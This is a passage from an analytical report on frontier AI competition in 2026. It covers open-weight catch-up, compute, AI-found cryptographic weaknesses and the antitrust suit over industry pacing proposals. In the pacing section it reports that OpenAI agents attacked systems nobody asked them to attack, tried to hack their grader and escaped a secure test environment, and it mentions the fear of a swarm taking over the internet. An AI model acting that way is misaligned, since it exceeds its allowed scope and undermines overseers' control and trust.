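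Published research does less to help followers catch up than it seems to, because leading laboratories read it too. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and code, and that this shared work keeps them close to the frontier despite a shortage of chips. But a leader that withholds its models can adopt every method its followers publish while sharing nothing in return except what its researchers take with them when they change employers.

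### Chips

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how much performance depends on compute and how much on private know-how. They related the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning to each model's training compute, release period and developer. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Technique mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell fiftyfold.

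A leader with more chips can therefore stay ahead at the frontier, while the training compute needed to reach its level from last year falls for everyone. The speed of that fall determines how long followers take. The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the recent rate at 16 to 60 times a year, counting post-training. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute waits 12 × ln 10 / ln *g* months to match what the leader has today. That is 25 months at the usual rate, 10 months at sixteenfold and just under 7 at sixtyfold.

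The lags of four to eight months in 2026 fit the high end, but they could also mean that followers had more than a tenth of the compute. MIRI's rate comes from models of 2023 to 2025, when followers could distil from nearly everything the leaders had. If distillation caused part of the fall in cost, followers would wait longer for a capability that the leaders never sell.

### Equal weights, unequal numbers of copies

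If a follower matches the leader and publishes the weights, everyone has the same model, but some can run more copies than others. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. The comparison here is between a company on this scale, a follower with a tenth of its budget and a university group with $1 million a year. It assumes that the company uses a tenth of its budget to run models for its own purposes and that one copy costs $10 an hour.

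| User | Copies running day and night | Time for a job of 100,000 copy-days |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 46,000 | About 2 days |
| Follower | 4,600 | About 22 days |
| University group | 11 | About 24 years |

A job of 100,000 copy-days might be a search for flaws in all the software that a country's banks use. The assumed price affects all the rows equally, so the ratios depend only on the budgets. Even a newcomer with enough money may find no chips to rent, because demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

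The advantage of running more copies is smaller for work that can't be divided, such as an experiment whose next step depends on the last result. It nearly disappears when a single success is enough, because an attacker who wants to break into one badly defended network doesn't need 46,000 copies. Open weights therefore narrow the gap more in single attacks than in research, where a leader could use its extra copies to develop a better next model. The leader can also download the follower's weights and run more copies of them than the follower can.

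### Who publishes, and why

Companies that publish weights usually have something to sell besides the model, or are trying to weaken a stronger competitor. Amazon, which released Ergo, rents out the servers that open models run on. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a 2024 essay. By April 2026, Epoch was describing reports that Meta's next model would be closed, and then that Meta had made a last-minute plan to offer open versions "eventually". Meta has since returned to publishing weights with Muse Spark Open. Baidu moved from closed to open after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba showed signs of moving the other way.

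Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of one model, GLM-5.3. When it launched the model in August 2026, it promised to release the weights two weeks later, after further safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The weights are now public, but Z.ai, which had presented the model as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions, briefly withheld them for much the same reason as Anthropic.

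Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July with more than 200 signatories, makes the American industry's case for publishing. The signatories argue that open weights create rivalry among developers, free customers from dependence on one supplier and keep the gains from AI out of "a few hands". They ask for cheaper access to computing and shared training data, and oppose premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow rules against unlawful extraction. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. It doesn't oblige anyone to publish a particular model, so a company could sign it and still withhold its best one.

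Lawmakers in Washington want to promote American open models and limit the use of Chinese ones. The House report's twelve recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Suzanne Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Neither the bar nor the bill would stop a private company from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. But under the bar, federal contractors would have to rely on Ergo or its successors for federal work, which would put them months further behind a developer that withholds its best model.

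### If the follower takes the lead

Publishing benefits a company that is behind, because it wins users who would otherwise go to the leader and gives away little that the leader doesn't already have. A company that overtakes the leader no longer has this reason to publish, and its government may stop it from publishing even before then. In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use.

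October's draft rules were milder. AsiaOne reports that they cover 23 AI technologies, with simplified licensing for open-source exports and no control over anything already public. They regulate the transfer of the technology itself but not access through websites and interfaces. They therefore restrict the kind of access that better checks a developer's power, since a company can close a customer's account but can't recall a downloaded file. Within days DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-linked account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the draft had not stopped publication near the frontier by then.

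If Moonshot did take the lead and stop publishing, everyone could keep running Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would soon fall behind. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models a year later would handle tasks about ten times as long. A trailing company would then have a reason to publish, but its models would be weaker than the leader's. Because most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, the Chinese government could end publication by several companies at once with a single decision.

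### Whether open weights limit power or spread danger

The House committees set out the case against open weights. Anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, according to public reports using a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Anthropic adds that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so a follower that publishes a copied model spreads its dangerous abilities without the protections.

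The letter's signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI, that defenders need models of comparable ability, and that closed models can also fail or leak, in ways outsiders can't see. Open weights also have the advantage that neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch off a copy already on somebody's own server. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top four places that month on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

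The reply about defenders is partly sound, but it depends on timing. A bank can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own systems, but it then has to develop and install fixes, while an attacker can use the first flaw that works. Restricted release gave the Glasswing partners months to do this work first, whereas publication gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day. The South Korean case is weak evidence of how large the danger is, because it doesn't show that the attacker would have failed without an open model.

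How much an equally capable published model helps also depends on how the owner uses the withheld one. If the owner is using it to outpace rivals in research or to make customers dependent, the published model gives those rivals and customers an alternative, and the main limit is chips. If a company or state is using its withheld model to break into networks, the published model protects the targets only where they use it to repair their systems faster. It also gives everyone else the same means of attack.

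## Whether rivals discipline each other: cryptographic weaknesses found by two laboratories

Open-weight developers took months to catch up with Mythos Preview. Another frontier laboratory, with its own chips and researchers, may be only weeks behind, so a company that withholds a strong model risks seeing a rival sell an equal one first. If that risk is large enough, no company can keep a strong model to itself for long. Events in the autumn of 2026 tested this idea, when Anthropic and OpenAI each found and kept secret a cryptographic weakness that endangered internet security.

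### Who knew, and when

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, so a faster way to solve one of them weakens every system that depends on it. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) lists online banking, private messages, hospital records and critical infrastructure among the things at risk.

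*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories and the US government began private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This mattered to the NSA because it helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks and is also the country's main code-breaking agency.

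In the months before December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in cryptography in use on the internet. Both companies promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December.

After weeks of rumours, the first official public statement came on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). These methods are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics from the weakened ones. The NSA said this was partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. In a joint statement with two other government offices, it added that the advances posed no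 "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to upgrade (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The government did not name the companies behind the discoveries. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the *Financial Times* named them on 3 December and that both companies confirmed it two days later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. By then cryptocurrency prices had plunged, and an American official was assuring reporters that nobody was draining bank accounts, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

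Many people confused these weaknesses with the results of four separate papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Those papers were about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. One described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and the other three supported the security of lattice methods. A panel of outside cryptographers saw the results before publication. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported the panel's finding that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which is itself far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Unlike the lattice papers, which are public and concern the replacement standards, the weaknesses that worried the NSA affect cryptography that people use today, and both companies are keeping their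 methods secret.

The companies and the government have not officially named the affected standards. They also have not explained whether the findings break those standards or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*).

### How soon the second laboratory got there

The companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness or who was first. The only account of the order comes from unnamed *New York Times* sources, relayed in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). Those sources said Anthropic had known since at least October of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. They said the weakness affected only a weaker version of the method, and that OpenAI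 replicated the finding in November.

If the account is right, those dates put OpenAI between a few days and a few months behind, so no company held this secret alone for long. Even a gap of several months would probably be shorter than the seven months that open-weight developers needed to match Mythos Preview on simulated networks.

It is less clear how OpenAI found the weakness. "Replicated" could mean that OpenAI knew of Anthropic's result and looked for the same weakness, whereas the companies' own word, "separately", suggests that it did not know of it. If OpenAI had no hint, any laboratory with a strong enough model might soon find the weakness too. If OpenAI had heard that a weakness existed, it had an advantage that a laboratory abroad might lack, at least until the NSA's warning gave everyone the same hint.

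Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters article, cites one source who said that Anthropic had put such research on hold in October. If both accounts are correct, OpenAI found the weakness while Anthropic had stopped working on the subject, so one company's restraint did not keep it secret.

This is a single case involving two American companies with similar methods and large computing budgets. It also has the same bias as other evidence on withheld models, because outsiders don't hear about a weakness that only one laboratory has found and kept secret.

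### Why two holders did not mean publication

Neither company published its method, with good reason, since publishing would have given it to attackers before anyone had repaired the affected systems. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the people who can fix it, give them time to do so, and then publish. Here the repair means replacing cryptography across much of the internet, which American and British authorities had hoped to finish by the start of 2031.

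A second discovery weakens the case for waiting, because a third laboratory could find the same flaw. This may have hastened the warning. VandeHei reports that the NSA went public sooner than even the companies expected, but he attributes this to alarm at their progress in general, including a fear that China could steal the work. He doesn't mention competition between the two companies as a reason.

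The warning also reached the government first, then allies and some large companies. One was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, whose chief executive said it had been briefed. Most of the banks, hospitals and software developers that depend on the cryptography had to work from a public notice that did not say which methods to worry about. If Anthropic knew by October, that notice came at least a month after its discovery.

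During that month the NSA, whose job includes reading other people's communications, knew about the weaknesses. There is no evidence that it used them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency had already known of them, a question he says only people with access to classified information can answer. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in whether the government keeps such a flaw secret. In his view, the official process for deciding this favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the civilian standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms.

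Outsiders can learn a little from how the informed companies behave. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, about three and a half years before the official goal. They can move faster than a typical hospital partly because they have more money and engineers. But they too expected to take several years, and changed their plans after the discoveries.

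The government then interfered with the competition. All three leading American laboratories paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to the sources in Geo News, and Google's work had almost stopped by November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do this sensitive work and a rule that companies must show it any significant code-breaking result first. The agency told the *New York Times* that it was collaborating with the laboratories and was not slowing technology down.

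A company that stops alone has to worry about what its rivals will find. When the government asks all domestic rivals to stop, the pressure to continue comes mainly from abroad. One of the sources told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories worked on the same problems throughout, they could have closed up to two thirds of the gap in this field. This is a rough upper limit, because the 90-day lag is a general estimate that may not apply to cryptography, and research doesn't advance at an even pace.

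Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the work instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI likewise noted in their statement that theirs were not the only research laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that the government was right to decide how companies do such research and who sees the results. Foreign competition may well end an American monopoly on the secret, but it wouldn't necessarily inform the public, because a Chinese laboratory that found the weakness could report it to its own government and keep quiet, as the American companies did.

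### Why competition should force release

Developers face much stronger pressure to release a model than to disclose a flaw in encryption, because a model has ordinary customers. The most direct pressure is revenue, since the developer has already paid for training and a finished model loses value as rivals improve. Customers who build their software around a rival's model may not come back. Researchers like to work where they can show others what they have made, and a company that appears to be falling behind will find it harder to recruit them or impress investors. Anthropic has had a further reason to care about investors since its initial public offering on 19 November. Redwood Research's finding that companies release models fairly soon after testing them fits this account.

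The argument holds only if selling a model earns more than keeping it. That may be false if the model is worth more inside the company, if chips are so scarce that serving customers takes them from the company's own staff, or if a release helps competitors copy the model.

Companies are trying to reduce the last of these problems. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese attempts to extract their models' abilities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). If this works, releasing a model becomes safer for its owner, so cooperation between rivals makes them more willing to sell. The campaign against copying could also weaken open-weight models as a check. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), advocates warn that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions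 on open-weight models, even those that other developers built independently.

### Selling now or holding: a worked example

Suppose a company has finished a model and is choosing between selling it now and holding it for *m* months. The choice depends on five other quantities:

- *s* is the monthly profit from selling the model, after the cost of running it for customers.
- *u* is the monthly value of the internal work that the same chips could do.
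- *d* is the share of that internal work that the company gives up to serve customers. It is 0 if the company has enough idle chips and 1 if every chip is busy.
- *L* is what the company loses by staying off the market for *m* months, in customers, recruits and prestige.
- *C* is the future profit that it loses by releasing now, because rivals learn from the model's answers.

The advantage of selling now is then

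*D* = *m*(*s* − *d* × *u*) + *L* − *C*

The company sells if *D* is positive and holds if it is negative. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The delay is four months in every row.

| Situation | *s* | *u* | *d* | *L* | *C* | *D* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 400 | 0.5 | 500 | 300 | +600 | Sell |
| Internal work is worth more | 300 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 300 | −600 | Hold |
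| Every chip is busy | 300 | 400 | 1 | 500 | 300 | −200 | Hold |
| The model is easy to copy | 300 | 400 | 0.5 | 500 | 1,200 | −300 | Hold |
| A rival sells an equal model | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 900 | 50 | +850 | Sell |
| A rival sells an equal model, and internal work is worth more | 200 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 900 | 50 | −350 | Hold |

In the starting case, the company's internal work is worth more per month than its sales, but it still sells because serving customers displaces only half of that work. Changing any one of the three conditions is enough to make the company withhold its model.

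A rival's launch lowers the company's profit from sales, because customers can now bargain. But the company also loses more by staying out of the market, and most of its fear of copying disappears, because anyone who wants to distil a model this good can use the rival's. In this example, the company becomes more eager to sell overall.

In the last row, the company stops selling once its internal work is worth more than $700 million a month if it has no rival on the market, or $825 million if it has one. Competition therefore raises the threshold, but the value of internal work can still pass it as the model gets better at AI research. Outsiders would struggle to tell when that had happened, because they can estimate a company's sales but not the value of its internal work.

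Real companies can also sell a smaller or more restricted version, an option the example leaves out. A smaller version needs fewer chips and a restricted one gives less away, so the company can keep its customers while holding back the abilities it values most. Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5. Such a company looks thoroughly disciplined by its rivals if we judge it by its launches.

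The same sum helps to explain why the companies kept the cryptographic weaknesses secret. Neither could lawfully sell them, so *s* was close to zero, and keeping them secret used no chips. That left the prestige of publishing, which was never likely to outweigh the public harm and government anger that publishing would cause.

### Results without the model: OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. By that count, the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check,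 according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs.

Publishing the results let OpenAI gain much of the prestige in *L* while incurring almost none of *C*. Publication also required no chips for serving customers, and it gave competitors very little to distil. Assuming an average of 20,000 tokens per manuscript, the collection came to about 14 million tokens, less than half a per cent of the 4 billion that Epoch considers enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The manuscripts also contain finished arguments, not the failed attempts that might show a competitor how the model works.

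Mathematicians can use the theorems, and where there is proof code they can check a result without trusting OpenAI. But nobody outside OpenAI could give the model a problem of their own, and a company that wanted its help with a commercial or scientific question had to wait for OpenAI to offer access.

Anthropic did the same with its lattice papers. It published the papers and proof code but kept the model that produced the results, which Martin reports was an internal research version of Claude. Within the same few months, Anthropic published a cryptographic result that threatened nobody and withheld one that did. Competition for prestige seems to encourage disclosure most when the results are safe to publish.

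It is hard to say why OpenAI kept its model off the market. The company may have wanted it for internal research, or the model may have been unfinished, unsafe or too expensive to run for customers. The case is consistent with the argument that rivalry pushes companies to show what they have, but several other motives would have led to the same manuscripts.

### Two launches in November

The best evidence that competition forces releases comes from ordinary products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

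The index had recently been rising by 14 points a year, so a five-point difference equaled about four months of progress. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.2 Astra, its customers would have been using a model about four months behind Anthropic's, and some would have left. This is the situation in the table where a rival already sells an equal model and the pressure to release is greatest.

Anthropic's launch can't have caused OpenAI to build a matching model, since eight days is far too short to train one. At most, it affected when OpenAI released a model that was already finished or nearly finished. The two companies may simply have been working to similar timetables.

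The tie also doesn't show that these were the best models either company had. Both companies were testing unreleased models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses. They did not name those models in their joint statement. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may have been among them, or the companies may still hold something stronger. If each company kept its best model for three months before selling it, their products would tie just as closely as if neither had held anything back.

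## When laboratories agree to slow down: the pacing proposals and the antitrust suit

Competition limits a developer's lead only while its rivals keep competing. In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down, and within a week four of their customers sued the companies for it.

### The proposal and the lawsuit

By June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow or pause development if other companies near the frontier verifiably did the same. More than 1,100 people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed a statement that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. According to The AI Daily Brief, they asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

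Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

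Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He acknowledged that the second step raised legal problems and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

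Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

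On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and seek an injunction and treble damages (three times their provable losses). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who may decide how to handle the danger.

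Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that, as of 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded. Responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December. On that timetable, the suit was still at its opening stage in early December.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". All three require at least two parties. Plaintiffs must show that the companies committed themselves to a common plan, but they can do so with circumstantial evidence and don't need a signed document.

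Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. Two petrol stations on the same corner may raise their prices on the same morning because each can see the other's sign. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. They quoted one chief executive who had said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court still ruled against the customers, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. Since then, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement rather than independent choices.

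Besides similar behaviour, the *Buist* plaintiffs point to Amodei's essay, which they describe as an offer, and the replies, which they describe as acceptances. *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps them. In that case, a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that an agreement could be inferred because each distributor went along knowing that the others had received the same request.

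The companies' case for coordination also helps the plaintiffs. If slowing down alone is against each company's interest, a company that does slow down probably expects its rivals to do the same. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties would make a pause effective, but would also prove that the companies had an agreement and show its terms.

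The plaintiffs' case is weak on what the companies agreed to do. Altman committed OpenAI to using outside evaluators, but that doesn't by itself slow development. The public statements that the plaintiffs rely on set no rate of progress, no trigger for stopping and no penalty for carrying on. Several executives may believe that progress should be slower without having promised one another anything. The companies may have made such a promise during their weeks of joint work, or that work may have involved only safety research.

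The plaintiffs have no internal documents that would settle this, but they could demand some if the case survives a motion to dismiss. Those documents might also show which unreleased models each company had, so the suit could reveal a withheld capability even if the plaintiffs lose. The public might still learn little, because courts often let companies keep trade secrets under seal.

### How a court would judge the agreement

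Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. The plaintiffs show that the agreement harms competition, the defendants show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiffs may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefits. The court then weighs the harms against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal *per se*, which means the court condemns them without hearing any justification.

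Felstead applies this distinction to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small. If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court may treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

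Amodei's proposal is milder than a pause, and courts usually condemn outright only practices they know well, so a judge would probably apply the rule of reason to loose talks about safety. A signed limit on how fast models may improve would be much riskier, because the plaintiffs could compare it to car makers agreeing not to build better engines.

### Whether slower progress harms buyers

Antitrust plaintiffs usually point to a price that rose. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they will pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose that competition would produce a model of quality *Q*, that the agreement produces one of quality *A*, and that a subscriber would pay *v* dollars a month for each additional point of quality. The monthly overcharge is then

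*v* × (*Q* − *A*)

If competition would add 14 points a year and the agreement halves that, *Q* − *A* reaches 7 points after a year. If each point is worth 50 cents a month, an invented figure, each subscriber is by then overpaying by $3.50 a month. Ten million subscribers would together lose $35 million a month, or $105 million after trebling.

When the plaintiffs sued, the alleged agreement was six days old and *Q* − *A* was close to zero. They concede that the agreement had not yet affected products, but argue that it had already changed what the companies would invest in and release. The launches of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November don't look like a slowdown, although work on both models had probably started before September. The request for an injunction is stronger than the request for damages because an injunction requires only a threatened loss. But *Q* is hard to estimate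 in either case, since nobody can observe the models that unrestrained competition would have produced.

The companies could reply that they are using the time to make their models safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". After that decision, defendants can't easily argue that competition itself is too dangerous.

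The laboratories could argue more narrowly that cooperation improves the product, for example through common safety tests that let customers compare models. This argument works better for shared tests than for a limit on the pace of development, because many of the people such a limit protects are not customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards pauses that depend on monitored tests, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. He still expects company lawyers to advise against such pauses, because even a successful defence could take years.

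### One company holding back

Section 1 applies to agreements between companies, so it does not cover a company that slows down alone. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI did not need an antitrust waiver to make that decision by itself.

The same is true of a company that finishes a strong model and keeps it for its own staff. Its subscribers have no claim under Section 1, even though they get a weaker product than it could sell them, which is the harm the *Buist* plaintiffs describe. Other antitrust rules cover a single firm's refusal to deal, but only in narrow circumstances. If two companies each withhold their best model for three months because each sees that the other is in no hurry, they resemble the petrol stations, and Section 1 does not reach them either.

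Section 1 therefore creates the most risk for companies that coordinate openly, with written terms and verification. Companies could avoid that risk by talking to one another less and withholding more on their own. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell how far the companies' internal models had advanced.

Government involvement makes a suit even harder. An informal request, like the NSA's reported one to pause cryptography research, doesn't automatically protect companies from antitrust law. But each laboratory could say that it was responding to the government and had promised its rivals nothing, and federal enforcers would be reluctant to sue over a pause their own government wanted.

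### The argument over an exemption

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A moat is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to keep rivals out. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

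Senators had tried earlier in the year, before the essay appeared, to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The White House instead produced a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord is voluntary, a company that slowed down could not tell a court that the law had required it to.

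Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and say that safety talks can go ahead without one. Companies can already work together without agreeing on speed, for example by publishing safety research, paying for common tests and lobbying Congress. Even the *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. A broad exemption would also let the companies with the best models discuss when to release them, and if everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead.

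In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead, that every part of the plan benefits it and that it can revise the plan whenever the terms become inconvenient. He thinks evaluators who depend on the industry for money and jobs would end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the fraudulent energy company Enron. He prefers government rules backed by heavy fines.

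Defenders of coordination reply that the companies cannot solve the problem separately. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but no laboratory paused. Each company may keep going because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals. Amodei adds that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from models that weak, whereas they can from current ones. Karpf's alternative also needs a government willing to regulate, and President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. This is a strong case for coordination, but it doesn't follow that the companies should set the terms.

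*AI & Antitrust*, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on 17 November 2026, collects the opinions of antitrust specialists. Most opposed an exemption, and several wanted the Justice Department to issue business review letters instead, in which it tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if courts accepted safety as an excuse for weaker competition, they would have to consider many other social goals too.

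Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcers, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the *Buist* suit. Felstead notes that an act of Congress ordering developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Congress had granted no exemption by the time the Chamber published its survey, and the specialists still disagreed about whether it should.

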